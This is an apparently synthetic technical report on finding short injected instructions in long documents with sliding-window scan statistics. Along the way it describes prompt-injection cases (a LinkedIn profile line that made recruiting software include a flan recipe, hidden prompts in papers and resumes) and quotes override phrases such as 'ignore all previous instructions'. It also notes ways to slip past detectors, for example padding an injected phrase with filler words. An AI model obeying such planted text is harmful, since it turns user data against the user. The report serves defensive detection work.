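# Locating short injected instructions inside long contexts with sliding-window statistics

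## What the monitor has to find, and why scoring the whole document misses it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models. The attacker plants an instruction in content the model is supposed to read as data, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. The attacker needs access only to a document the model will read, not to the model or the conversation.

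In one harmless example, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that AI tools were writing the recruiting messages he received on LinkedIn. According to Anna Good of the Daily Dot, he added a line to his profile telling any language model to disregard its earlier instructions and include a flan recipe in its message to him. Soon afterwards, a recruiter emailed him a message containing a flan recipe. The profile was only supposed to provide background for a message about a job, but about twenty words in it changed what the software wrote.

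People have also hidden instructions in documents for their own gain. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, discusses 18 preprints that contained concealed instructions to AI reviewers, some in white text. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reports on a study of 200,000 resumes, one in a hundred of which carried hidden instructions. Human readers may be unable to see such instructions. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants a PDF algebra quiz with five numbered problems on the visible page and a sixth that only software could find, in the text layer. Both assistants solved all six, though Howard ran each only once. A monitor, which checks documents before they reach the model, therefore has to work on the text that software extracts, not on the page as a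 person sees it.

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A research paper or an email thread can run to tens of thousands of tokens, while an injected instruction may take up only a few dozen.

### Detecting, locating and removing

A monitor can do three jobs: detection, locating and removal. Detection gives a yes-or-no answer for the whole document on whether it contains an injected instruction. Locating finds where the instruction is. *RedVisor* (2026) defines locating as a function that takes the input and returns the subset of segments that carry the attacker's text. For a single unbroken injection, the first and last tokens are enough to specify the location. Removal takes the injected text out of the document so that the model can do its original task on the rest.

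Detection errors carry over into removal. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a method that splits a document into segments and uses a detector to find the ones that contain injected instructions. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this method on documents of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, using a detector called DataSentinel to decide whether there was anything to remove. DataSentinel flagged every clean document, so the removal step cut clean text. In a task where the model had to say which of 30 Wikipedia paragraphs matched a summary, accuracy on clean inputs fell from 100% to 27%.

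The monitor's most important job here is to locate the injected instruction. A monitor that locates the suspicious text can show a reviewer forty tokens instead of forty pages, and it can remove that text without discarding the rest of the document. Searching for a location also makes detection much easier, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Scores, windows and errors

Suppose a document has n tokens, and a scorer gives each one a token score, which is higher where the text looks more like an injected instruction. We rescale the scores so that benign text has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The injected span is the run of L consecutive tokens that contains the attacker's instruction. The signal strength, δ, is how far the mean score inside that span rises above the benign mean, in standard deviations of benign scores.

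A window is a run of w consecutive tokens that the monitor scores together. The monitor moves the window s tokens at a time through the document and raises an alarm wherever the window's score exceeds a threshold.

A false alarm, or type I error, is an alarm on benign text. A miss, or type II error, is a contaminated document that raises no alarm. Power, or recall, is the probability that a contaminated document raises an alarm, which equals one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but increases the miss rate. *On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2010) defines the risk of a test as the sum of the two error rates. Tossing a coin without looking at the document gives a risk of 1, which is a useful baseline for detectors.

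A false alarm rate can be measured per window or per document, and confusing the two can make a monitor unusable. The document-level rate is the share of benign documents in which at least one window raises an alarm, and it is the rate that a person reading the alarms will notice. Suppose a benign document of 20,000 tokens is cut into 500 separate windows of 40 tokens, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The document will produce five false alarms on average. If the windows are independent, the chance that it produces at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Overlapping windows share tokens, so this calculation doesn't hold for them.

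Even a 1% false alarm rate per document can produce many false alarms. In the resume study that Nordqvist describes, about 2,000 of the 200,000 resumes contained hidden instructions. A monitor that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 1,980 false alarms and 2,000 correct ones.

### A running example

The examples throughout use a document of n = 20,000 tokens with an injected span of L = 40 tokens. Scores are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is 0 in benign text and δ = 1 inside the span. The monitor is not given the span's location.

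Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, study this model, an interval of raised mean at an unknown place in Gaussian noise, as the prototype for a wide class of detection problems. They expect their conclusions to hold, at least qualitatively, for non-Gaussian noise. Real token scores are also not independent, since neighbouring words tend to resemble each other. When neighbouring scores rise and fall together, a window's total varies more than the model allows, so the figures below are too optimistic.

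A rise of one standard deviation is a modest signal. A random token from the injected span scores higher than a random benign token only about 76% of the time. No threshold on single tokens could work, because thousands of benign tokens score above the average injected one. The monitor has to add scores across tokens, and how well it detects the injection depends on which tokens it includes in the sum.

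### How averaging dilutes the signal

The simplest approach is to average all 20,000 scores. The 40 injected tokens raise the total by δL = 40, which raises the average by 40/20,000 = 0.002. Chance variation in the average has a standard deviation, or standard error, of 1/√20,000 ≈ 0.0071. The injection therefore moves the average by

δL/√n = 40/141.4 ≈ 0.28 standard errors.

Now add up only the 40 tokens of the injected span. The total still rises by 40, but the noise in it comes from 40 tokens and not 20,000, so its standard deviation is √40 ≈ 6.3. The shift is

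δL/√L = δ√L ≈ 6.3 standard errors.

The sum over the whole document contains the same signal as the sum over the injected span, but it also includes noise from 19,960 other tokens. This lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √(n/L), about 22.

The sum of the two error rates is smallest when the threshold is halfway between the benign and contaminated means. At that threshold, the sum is 0.89 for the whole-document average, not much better than the 1 a coin flip would give, and about 0.002 for a window lying exactly on the span. To shift the whole-document average by 6.3 standard errors at the same δ, the attacker would have to write an instruction of nearly 900 tokens.

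The loss depends on document length, so the same detector can work reasonably well on short texts and fail on long ones. The table uses the same 40-token span and δ = 1, with the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate on the whole-document average.

| Document length (tokens) | Shift of the average (standard errors) | Power at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 8% |
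| 20,000 | 0.28 | 2% |

Comparing 0.28 with 6.3 somewhat overstates the window's advantage, because it assumes the window is already on the span. A monitor has to try every position, and among thousands of windows a few will score high by chance. This raises the score a window needs to stand out, but only moderately. Chan and Walther point out that the maximum of n independent standard normal values behaves like √(2 log n), which is about 4.5 for n = 20,000. A window score of 6.3 is usually high enough to stand out from these chance scores.

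Addario-Berry and colleagues prove a lower bound on the risk of any test in this model. For a span of 40 tokens, it implies that once δ falls to about 0.17, the two error rates must add up to at least one half, however the monitor combines the scores. Using windows therefore cannot make up for a scorer that barely separates injected text from benign text, although it does recover signal that averaging loses.

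### What happens to real detectors

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests defenses on long documents. Its inputs run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, while most earlier benchmarks used tens to a few hundred. It covers four scenarios in which a model reads a document and gives a judgment or a summary: reviewing a research paper, screening a resume, reviewing a code change and summarizing an email thread. For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents piece by piece. The benchmark also includes real documents, such as rejected submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and emails from the Enron archive.

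The attacker's goal depends on the scenario. For a paper under review, for example, the goal might be a score of 8 or 9. In the detector tests, the injected text imitated a message from someone in authority, such as the conference's organizing committee. Each detector received the whole document. The ranges below cover the four synthetic sets.

| Detector | Benign documents flagged | Contaminated documents missed |
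|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

The DistilBERT classifier flags every document and the DeBERTa classifier flags none, so both have a risk of exactly 1 and their output doesn't help determine whether a document is contaminated. PIShield, which uses signals inside a language model, raised no false alarms in any scenario but missed 13% of the attacks in code review and 85% of those in email. With 100 benign documents per scenario, zero false alarms is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Results on the real documents were similar.

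Geng and colleagues had found similar failures on six other sets of long documents. DataSentinel and Attention Tracker flagged every clean document, while Prompt Guard flagged none of them but missed 50% to 99% of the attacks. The two teams share an author, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but the documents and tasks were different.

The evidence doesn't support attributing all of this to dilution. The benchmark's standard attack on papers is a paragraph of about 130 words, several times longer than the span in the running example. At perhaps 170 tokens, it would shift the average of a 20,000-token document by 1.2 standard errors, which is weak but larger than the running example's 0.28. Also, none of these detectors literally averages token scores.

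DataSentinel's false alarms seem to have a different cause. It gives a detection model an instruction of its own along with the document, and treats a failure to follow that instruction as a sign of injection. A long benign document might well cause the same failure. Thresholds may also be a problem. A threshold tuned on short texts can be wrong for long ones, so that the detector flags everything or nothing even if its scores still separate injected documents from clean ones. Some classifiers also cut off their input after a fixed number of tokens, so they miss any instruction past that point.

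Liu and colleagues name dilution and the position of the injected text as two plausible causes that could operate together, and say they cannot separate the two with their experiments. They do show that length matters. In one test they kept the paper, the attack and the model fixed and varied only the amount of benign text around the injection. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack succeeded 0% of the time when the model saw only the abstract, 2% with two more sections and 78% with the full paper. The size of the last jump is uncertain, because 78% matches the average over all four scenarios elsewhere in their results, where paper review alone comes to 100%, but the success rate clearly rose. Cutting documents into segments before running the detectors did not solve the problem, since smaller segments led to fewer misses but many more false alarms.

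A second matched comparison gave mixed results. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, expanded 694 short question-answering contexts to about 4,000 words each. One defense, a reminder telling the model not to follow instructions in the data, let 43% of attacks through on the short versions and 81% on the long ones. The researchers attribute this to longer contexts diluting the reminder. But another defense, repeating the user's question after the document, worked better on the long versions. For all three models they tested, the success rate averaged over five kinds of attack was 4 to 9 percentage points lower than on the short versions.

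Any monitor that averages scores over a whole document will dilute the signal from a short injection, but dilution is only one possible explanation for why existing detectors fail. A monitor can avoid dilution by adding up scores locally and finding the highest local total. This first requires a way to score each token or short passage, then a statistic that slides a window over the scores and keeps the largest result. Next, the monitor needs a threshold that keeps the document-level false alarm rate within its limit, even though any of thousands of overlapping windows could exceed it. Because the attacker chooses L, the window's length and step must be chosen carefully. CUSUM, a running sum that restarts whenever it would fall below zero, avoids fixing a length. After an alarm, the monitor still has to mark where the injected span begins and ends. The report then covers harder conditions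 that arise in practice: benign documents that contain their own instructions, text whose scores drift from one part to the next, and attackers who know how the monitor works. It ends with tests on real traffic.

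## Giving every token or passage a score

The running example assumed a score that rises by one standard deviation inside the injected span. Real scores measure different things, and some barely rise on a plainly written instruction. They are easier to compare as approximations to the best possible score, which statistical theory defines.

### The ideal score

Suppose we knew how often each token x appears in benign text and how often it appears in injected instructions. Call these probabilities p₀(x) and p₁(x). The log-likelihood ratio of the token is

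log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)].

A token's score is the log of the ratio between its frequency in injected instructions and its frequency in benign text. The score is positive for tokens more common in injected instructions and negative for tokens more common in benign text. If "ignore" is one in every 100 words of injected instructions but one in every 20,000 words of benign text, the ratio is 200 and the score is log 200 ≈ 5.3. If "the" makes up 4% of injected text and 5% of benign text, its score is log 0.8 ≈ −0.22.

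When tokens are independent, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn products into sums, so adding the token scores gives the log-likelihood ratio of the whole passage. This is the reason to add scores across a window instead of, say, counting the high ones.

Flagging every passage whose log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold detects injections at least as often as any other way of combining the tokens with the same false alarm rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933. A monitor in effect has a list of passages that it will flag. Each passage on the list adds its probability under benign text to the false alarm rate, and its probability under injected text to the power, which is the chance of detecting an injection. For a given limit on the false alarm rate, the monitor gets the most power by listing the passages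 with the highest ratio of injected to benign probability, and these are the passages above the threshold.

In the running example, a token with score x has a log-likelihood ratio of δx − δ²/2, which is x − 0.5 when δ = 1. The constant term has the same total in every window of equal length, so summing the raw scores ranks those windows in the same order as summing the ratios. The constant matters only when the length varies, as it does with CUSUM.

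Real tokens depend on each other, but in theory the sum is still exact if both probabilities take the preceding tokens into account. The bigger problem is p₁, because the attacker decides how injected text reads and can change it at any time. Every practical score therefore replaces p₁ with an assumption or with a sample of known attacks.

### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to the token given the tokens before it. Any model that exposes its token probabilities can be used, including a small one unrelated to the model under attack.

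Surprisal uses only the benign half of the likelihood ratio. It is the right score against an attacker who picks every token at random, because p₁ is then the same for all tokens and the log-likelihood ratio is the surprisal minus a constant. A jailbreak suffix is a string that an algorithm appends to a request so that a model stops refusing it. In 2023, random tokens were a reasonable approximation of these suffixes, because early ones were mostly gibberish. Windowed perplexity, a defense from that year, computes perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) over short stretches of a prompt to find the gibberish.

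Newer algorithms produce fluent suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested perplexity on 1,012 prompts with suffixes and 1,012 benign ones. Perplexity over the whole prompt did no better than chance on any of six models, largely because they chose benign prompts whose perplexity resembled that of the fluent attacks. Windowed perplexity did a little better. Its best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.74 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt.

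Next-token entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the next token arrives:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is the surprisal that the model expects on average, and it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that optimized suffixes often raise entropy for many tokens in a row, and they built a CUSUM detector on this. They suggest that high entropy gives the attacker more plausible tokens to choose from.

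This explanation wouldn't apply to the line about a flan recipe on Mattis's LinkedIn profile, because no algorithm searched for its wording. The line's surprisal probably rises where the subject changes, but it should soon fall again, since the model predicts the later words of the instruction from the earlier ones. Both scores are likely to be weak at detecting instructions in ordinary English.

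### Classifiers that score short passages

A classifier learns the difference between p₀ and p₁ from examples. If it trains on equal numbers of injected and benign passages and outputs a calibrated probability p, then log [p/(1 − p)] estimates the passage's log-likelihood ratio, at least for attacks like those in its training set.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes DeFuse, a low-compute method that scores passages to detect instructions that wait for a trigger. A typical target is an instruction to forward all emails once the user says "thanks". DeFuse moves a 15-word window through the text five words at a time. FastText, a method for representing words as vectors, turns each window into 384 numbers. A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a calibration step converts the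 total into a probability. The document's score is its highest window score.

This is similar to adding up token scores, because FastText usually represents a passage by averaging the vectors of its words. When it does, the SVM's score is the average of 15 word scores plus a constant, and each word contributes the same amount wherever it appears.

The researchers trained DeFuse on 7,844 texts, half of them Enron emails and half synthetic attacks built from templates. They never inserted the attacks into emails during training, so the classifier couldn't learn to associate attacks with the topics of the surrounding text. They then compared 20 combinations of encoder and classifier on 4,004 new documents. FastText with the SVM reached an AUC of 0.9997, where AUC is the probability that a random contaminated document scores higher than a random benign one. Slower encoders based on larger language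 models did slightly worse. For comparison, the AUC for single tokens in the running example is 0.76.

DeFuse needs only the text and takes about a millisecond for a short document. But its test attacks came from the same generator as its training attacks, so the AUC mostly shows that it recognizes the generator's phrasing. On live traffic from an AI agent, a retrained version also scored 4.5% of benign texts at 0.9999 or higher. These scores were too close together for any usable threshold to achieve the 1% false alarm rate the researchers wanted. They had to use a much stricter threshold, at which 25.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 34.3% with no defense. When they allowed 5% false alarms, only 3.0% succeeded. A score needs to distinguish between texts at the top of its range because the threshold will be there.

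A classifier can also score single tokens. *CommandSans* (2025) describes a model that labels whether each token is part of an instruction to an AI system, much as a part-of-speech tagger labels words as nouns or verbs. In one training text, an email asks John to post an application and make a payment, and a note after it asks the email assistant to send bank statements to an outside address. Only the note is labeled as an instruction to an AI system, although the requests to John are instructions too.

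### Probes on a model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally for each token. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes them as input. The monitor therefore needs access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial services unless the provider runs the probe.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that a logistic regression could separate injected from benign inputs with at least 80% accuracy at every layer of a model. But the early layers had little effect on whether the model complied. Replacing activations up to layer 16 never changed the probability of resisting the attack by more than 0.09, while replacing them at layer 24 raised it from 0.57 to 0.93. An early-layer probe therefore detects that an instruction is present, whether or not the model will follow it. This suits a monitor,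 which should also flag attacks that fail. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a similar probe in agents and inserts text into the agent's reasoning when the result is positive.

An accuracy of 80% on whole inputs is weak evidence of how well a probe would score a single token in a long document. Many probes give only one score per input. For example, PIShield, one of the detectors that did badly on *LongPIBench*'s long documents, uses the activations at the last token. To locate the injection, a monitor has to apply a probe at every token or run it separately on each passage.

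Scoring time depends on whether the activations already exist. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured 139 milliseconds per document for PIShield when it had to run its own 8-billion-parameter model. If the agent already runs on that model, reading the activations and applying the probe takes about 0.6 milliseconds.

### Attention

When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the preceding tokens. Tokens with a larger share have more influence on that head's output.

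PISanitizer, the defense Geng and colleagues propose, uses this by encouraging the attack. It gives Llama 3.1 8B a document and an instruction to do anything the document says, then has the model produce a single token. If the document contains an instruction, attention from that token tends to concentrate on it.

For each token in the document, PISanitizer averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average. It smooths these scores over about five tokens, finds the peaks and groups peaks within about ten tokens of each other. If the highest score in the strongest group exceeds a threshold, PISanitizer deletes that group and starts again, up to five times.

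On six sets of long documents, PISanitizer deleted 90% of all injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deleted were injected. It removed an average of 0.81 tokens from clean documents. For questions about Wikipedia articles, a standard attack succeeded 66% of the time without a defense and 1% of the time with PISanitizer. The cleaning step took about 1.8 seconds per document. Because Llama does the scoring, PISanitizer can also protect closed models such as GPT-5.

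The instruction to follow anything in the document was important. When the researchers replaced it with the user's real question, the model also attended to passages that answered the question, and PISanitizer deleted some of them. Answer quality on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

Geng and colleagues also tested judging each token separately. A high threshold let 16% of attacks succeed, while a low one cut this to 2% but made answers on clean documents worse. When the system grouped neighbouring tokens, 1% of attacks succeeded and answers on clean documents got no worse. This is direct evidence, on real attention scores, for combining the scores of neighbouring tokens.

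Because attention weights add up to 1, doubling the length of a benign document roughly halves the typical weight of its tokens, so a fixed threshold may not suit all lengths. A strong injection also draws weight away from any other injections in the same document, which is a good reason to run PISanitizer again after each deletion.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, which trains a classifier on attention weights instead of setting a threshold on them. Rennervate records the attention from each of the first 32 response tokens to each input token, in every head of every layer. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 32,768 numbers per input token. A small network then scores each input token, using two separate pooling steps to learn which response tokens and which heads matter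 most. Rennervate averages these scores over five tokens and flags the text if more than five tokens in a row look injected.

The researchers tested Rennervate with five language models on 5,000 injected and 5,000 benign texts. It flagged between 0.46% and 2.42% of the benign texts and missed between 0.30% and 1.82% of the attacks. Its accuracy was 97.88% to 99.58%, but fell as low as 80% in one case on datasets it had not trained on. Rennervate is harder to deploy than PISanitizer because it needs access to the internals of the model that does the user's task, and that model has to start responding before Rennervate can score anything.

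*BASIS* (2026) takes a simpler approach and compares how much attention each head gives to the user's instruction and to the data. Its probe uses only the most informative heads to predict whether an injection is present and whether it succeeds. These predictions apply to the whole prompt and don't locate the injection.

### Style, known phrases and relevance to the task

An injected instruction usually has a different author from the rest of the document. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tries to detect the change of author. The detector computes nine features for each 50-token window, including word length, punctuation, capital letters and the share of commands, then compares neighbouring windows using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It doesn't run on texts under 100 tokens because the features are too unstable at that length.

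Adding this detector to a set of pattern-matching rules raised F1 from 0.889 to 1.000 on synthetic documents that Munirathinam generated. On 50 new business documents, 30 of them with paraphrased injections, the style detector alone scored 0.000. The payloads in the synthetic documents included commands in capital letters, which are easy to detect with these features.

Munirathinam's second detector looks for known attack phrases, using an algorithm that biologists developed to match DNA and protein sequences. It compares the text with 187 phrases, adding 3 points for each identical word and 2 for each listed synonym, and subtracting 1 for each mismatch or extra word. If all four words count as synonyms, "disregard every prior directive" scores 8 against "ignore all previous instructions". An exact match would score 12, so the normalized score is 8/12, or 0.67, which is above the threshold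 of 0.6. By the same arithmetic, inserting five filler words into the original phrase would lower its score to 7/12, or 0.58, and the detector would miss it.

On a public set of 60 attacks, many of them paraphrased, this raised the number caught from 1 to 14 without flagging any of the 56 benign texts. On another set of 339 benign texts, chosen because they contain words typical of attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 13.

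Other scores compare the document with the user's request. MINE, the method of Phan and colleagues, splits the text into passages of at least 50 characters and represents each one by an embedding, a vector that captures its meaning. It scores a set of passages by averaging their embeddings and computing the cosine similarity r between this average and the embedding of the user's question. It converts r to −½ log(1 − r²), so a similarity of 0.6 becomes 0.22 and a similarity of 0.2 becomes only 0.02, and subtracts a penalty that grows as the passages differ more from each other. To choose the set, MINE gives every passage a weight, adjusts the weights to raise the score, and keeps a fixed number of passages with the highest weights. Because this number is fixed, MINE has no false alarm rate in the usual sense. It also seems better suited to narrow questions than to a request to summarize a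 whole report, where no passage is especially close to the request.

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) describes SONAR, which uses a language inference model to estimate whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. SONAR gives each sentence in the document two scores. The alignment score, a, is the probability that the user's instruction implies the sentence minus the probability that the instruction contradicts it. The contradiction score, c, is the probability that the sentence contradicts the instruction. A sentence about a company's revenue should score near zero on both, while a command to ignore previous instructions should have low alignment and high contradiction.

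### Putting scores on a common scale

These scores come in different units and require different kinds of access.

| Score | What it applies to | Access needed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal or entropy | Token | Token probabilities | 0 upwards |
| Text classifier | Passage or token | Text only | 0 to 1 |
| Activation probe | Input, passage or token | Model internals | 0 to 1 |
| Attention | Token | Model internals | Sums to 1 within each head |
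| Style change | Pair of neighbouring windows | Text only | 0 to 1 |
| Phrase matching | Stretch of text | Text and a list of phrases | 0 to 1 |
| Alignment with the task | Sentence | Text and the user's instruction | −1 to 1 |

Standardization puts them on the scale of the running example, where benign text has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The monitor subtracts a typical benign score and divides by the usual spread of benign scores. The mean and standard deviation are the obvious choices, but a single extreme value can distort both. Take ten scores:

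2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 31.

The ten scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 8.1, so the score of 31 is only 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. Among ten values, none can be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, however extreme it is, because an outlier also increases the standard deviation.

The median is 4.5, and the distances from it, in order, are 0.5 four times, 1.5 three times, 2.5 twice and 26.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 1.5. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, here 2.2. The standardized score of 31 is (31 − 4.5)/2.2, or about 12.

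A monitor also needs a baseline for typical text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the system prompt, the fixed instructions a developer gives the model, and compute the median and median absolute deviation (MAD) of its token entropies. This requires no extra data, and an attacker who controls only a document can't change the baseline. But a system prompt is often short, and a document full of tables or code may differ from it even when it contains no injected instructions.

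A collection of benign documents gives a more stable baseline if it resembles the monitor's real traffic. Szczepaniak and colleagues used Enron emails to set DeFuse's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. On four other collections, with every document cut to 100 words, the rate was between 3.6% and 8.5%. On full-length documents, the rate rose much further because longer documents contain more windows.

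The document itself can also serve as the baseline, as in SONAR. SONAR standardizes a and c across the document's sentences, subtracts the standardized a from the standardized c, and flags sentences whose result is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Datta and colleagues give the example of a technical manual whose sentences have contradiction scores around 0.02. A fixed threshold of 0.50 would miss an injected command that scores 0.20, but the command stands out from the rest of the manual.

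The drawback is that the absolute size of the score no longer matters. If nine sentences have a contradiction score of 0.01, the tenth is 3 standard deviations above the mean whether it scores 0.02 or 0.99. Even in clean text, several sentences in a long document will look extreme. If the totals follow a normal distribution, about 6.7% of clean sentences exceed SONAR's cutoff. A clean ten-sentence document then has a 50% chance of at least one flag, and a clean 100-sentence document is almost certain to have one.

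SONAR also forces a flag by selecting the sentence with the highest total when none qualifies, so that a well-disguised attack doesn't get through. In texts of two or three sentences, much of the flagging comes from this fallback, because no value among three can be 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. The clean texts in one of Datta and colleagues' main tests averaged 2.2 sentences. On clean inputs, SONAR lowered models' task success rate by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

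SONAR stops most attacks. With Llama 3 8B, each of four kinds of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time on the same benchmark, although attacks succeeded 15% of the time on coding tasks from another benchmark. The most suspicious sentence is often only part of the injection, so SONAR also removes sentences connected to the ones it flags. Without this step, attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions succeeded 25% of the time instead of 1.4%.

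### Why whole-document classifiers misjudge fragments

Detectors trained on whole documents can be less accurate when run on individual windows. *PromptLocate* found this with standard detectors and retrained one on segments containing partial instructions. Liu and colleagues also got many more false alarms when they cut long documents into smaller pieces.

A threshold set on long documents can fail on short windows, partly because average scores vary more over short passages. Suppose a classifier averages word scores that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in benign text. Over 500 words, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, so a threshold of 0.134 is three standard deviations above the mean and benign documents rarely reach it. Over 15 words, the standard deviation is 0.26, so the same threshold is only half a standard deviation above the mean and about 30% of benign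 windows exceed it. The monitor therefore has to compute its baseline from benign windows of the length it will use.

Adjusting the threshold won't fix a classifier that relies on features missing from short passages. A window may contain only half an instruction, or an instruction without the surrounding text that makes it look out of place. The best way to represent text can also change with passage length. When Szczepaniak and colleagues switched from whole documents to 15-word windows, their ranking of encoders reversed, and GloVe, an older set of word vectors, came last. They attribute this to a window having too few words for GloVe to average.

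Probes have the same problem in the other direction. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained PIShield on activations from texts cut off at 256 tokens, then ran it on inputs of up to 4,096. Its AUC on a test set of short texts was 0.9996, but on agent traffic 29.2% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 9.7% for the original version. The researchers attribute this to the difference in length.

Training on windows requires knowing where each injection is. If we cut a contaminated document of 20,000 tokens into 500 windows, a 40-token instruction falls in one or two of them. Labelling all 500 as injected would make at least 498 labels wrong. For Rennervate, Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 injected texts. They inserted the injections themselves, so they could record the first and last character of each one.

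## Sliding a window over the scores: the scan statistic

The monitor now has a standardized score for every token and needs to find the stretch where the scores run high. It places a window of w tokens at each position in turn, adds up the scores inside and keeps the largest total. If the scores are x₁ to xₙ, the window starting at token t has the score

Z_t = (x_t + x_{t+1} + … + x_{t+w−1}) / √w.

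The scan statistic is the largest Z_t over all t from 1 to n − w + 1. Dividing by √w gives every window score a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in benign text, as long as the token scores are independent. The highest-scoring window also gives a first estimate of where the injection is.

This works because injected tokens are next to each other. According to *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011), the smallest detectable rise in the mean falls by a factor of roughly √L when L raised scores are consecutive rather than scattered. For a 40-token injection, that is a factor of about six.

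### Why the largest window sum

Suppose the monitor knew that any injection would occupy exactly the w tokens starting at t. Each token contributes δx − δ²/2 to the log-likelihood ratio, so the whole window contributes

δS_t − wδ²/2,

where S_t is the sum of its scores. The monitor doesn't know δ, but it can use the value that makes this expression largest, which is S_t/w, the average score in the window. Substituting it gives S_t²/(2w), or Z_t²/2. Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, derives the scan statistic from this formula. The position is unknown too, so the monitor also takes the maximum over t. An injection can only raise the scores, so negative sums don't count as evidence, and the best window is the one with the largest Z_t.

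This is a generalized likelihood-ratio test, which replaces each unknown quantity with the value that fits the data best. Windows of equal length rank in the same order whatever δ is, so a monitor can run the scan without estimating how much an attack will raise the scores, though it must still choose w.

### Computing the scan with a running sum

Each window drops the first token of the previous window and adds the next token in the document. After summing the scores in the first window, the monitor can get each later sum by adding the score that enters and subtracting the one that leaves. For a 20,000-token document and a 40-token window, this takes about 40,000 additions and subtractions, compared with nearly 780,000 additions for summing every window from scratch.

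Here are 15 scores, with an injection at tokens 8 to 11:

0.2, −0.9, 2.1, −0.6, −1.1, 0.5, −0.3, **1.4, 0.6, 1.7, 0.9**, −0.8, 0.4, −1.3, 0.1.

With w = 4, there are 12 windows, and √w = 2.

| Window | Score leaving | Score entering | Sum | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | – | – | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 2–5 | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3–6 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 4–7 | 2.1 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
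| 5–8 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6–9 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| 7–10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.70 |
| **8–11** | −0.3 | 0.9 | **4.6** | **2.30** |
| 9–12 | 1.4 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| 10–13 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| 11–14 | 1.7 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −0.40 |
| 12–15 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.6 | −0.80 |

The scan statistic is 2.30 and comes from the window that covers the injection exactly. Token 3, which is benign, has the highest single score, 2.1, but no window containing it scores above 0.45. The sum of all 15 scores is only 0.75 standard errors above zero.

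A score of 2.30 is still weak evidence. A single benign window reaches it about 1% of the time, so the highest score among 12 benign windows could reach it up to 13% of the time. The next section sets a threshold that accounts for the number of windows.

Chan and Walther use a different shortcut, which is more convenient for a monitor that tries several window lengths. They first compute the cumulative sums C_k = x₁ + … + x_k. The sum of a window of any length w starting at position t then takes one subtraction, C_{t+w−1} − C_{t−1}. In the example, C₇ = −0.1 and C₁₁ = 4.5, so the window's sum is again 4.6.

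### Counting flagged tokens

Some detectors only label each token as suspicious or not. The scan statistic is then the largest number of flagged tokens in any window. If we flag every token in the example that scores above 1, we flag tokens 3, 8 and 10. The largest count is 2, in windows 7–10 and 8–11.

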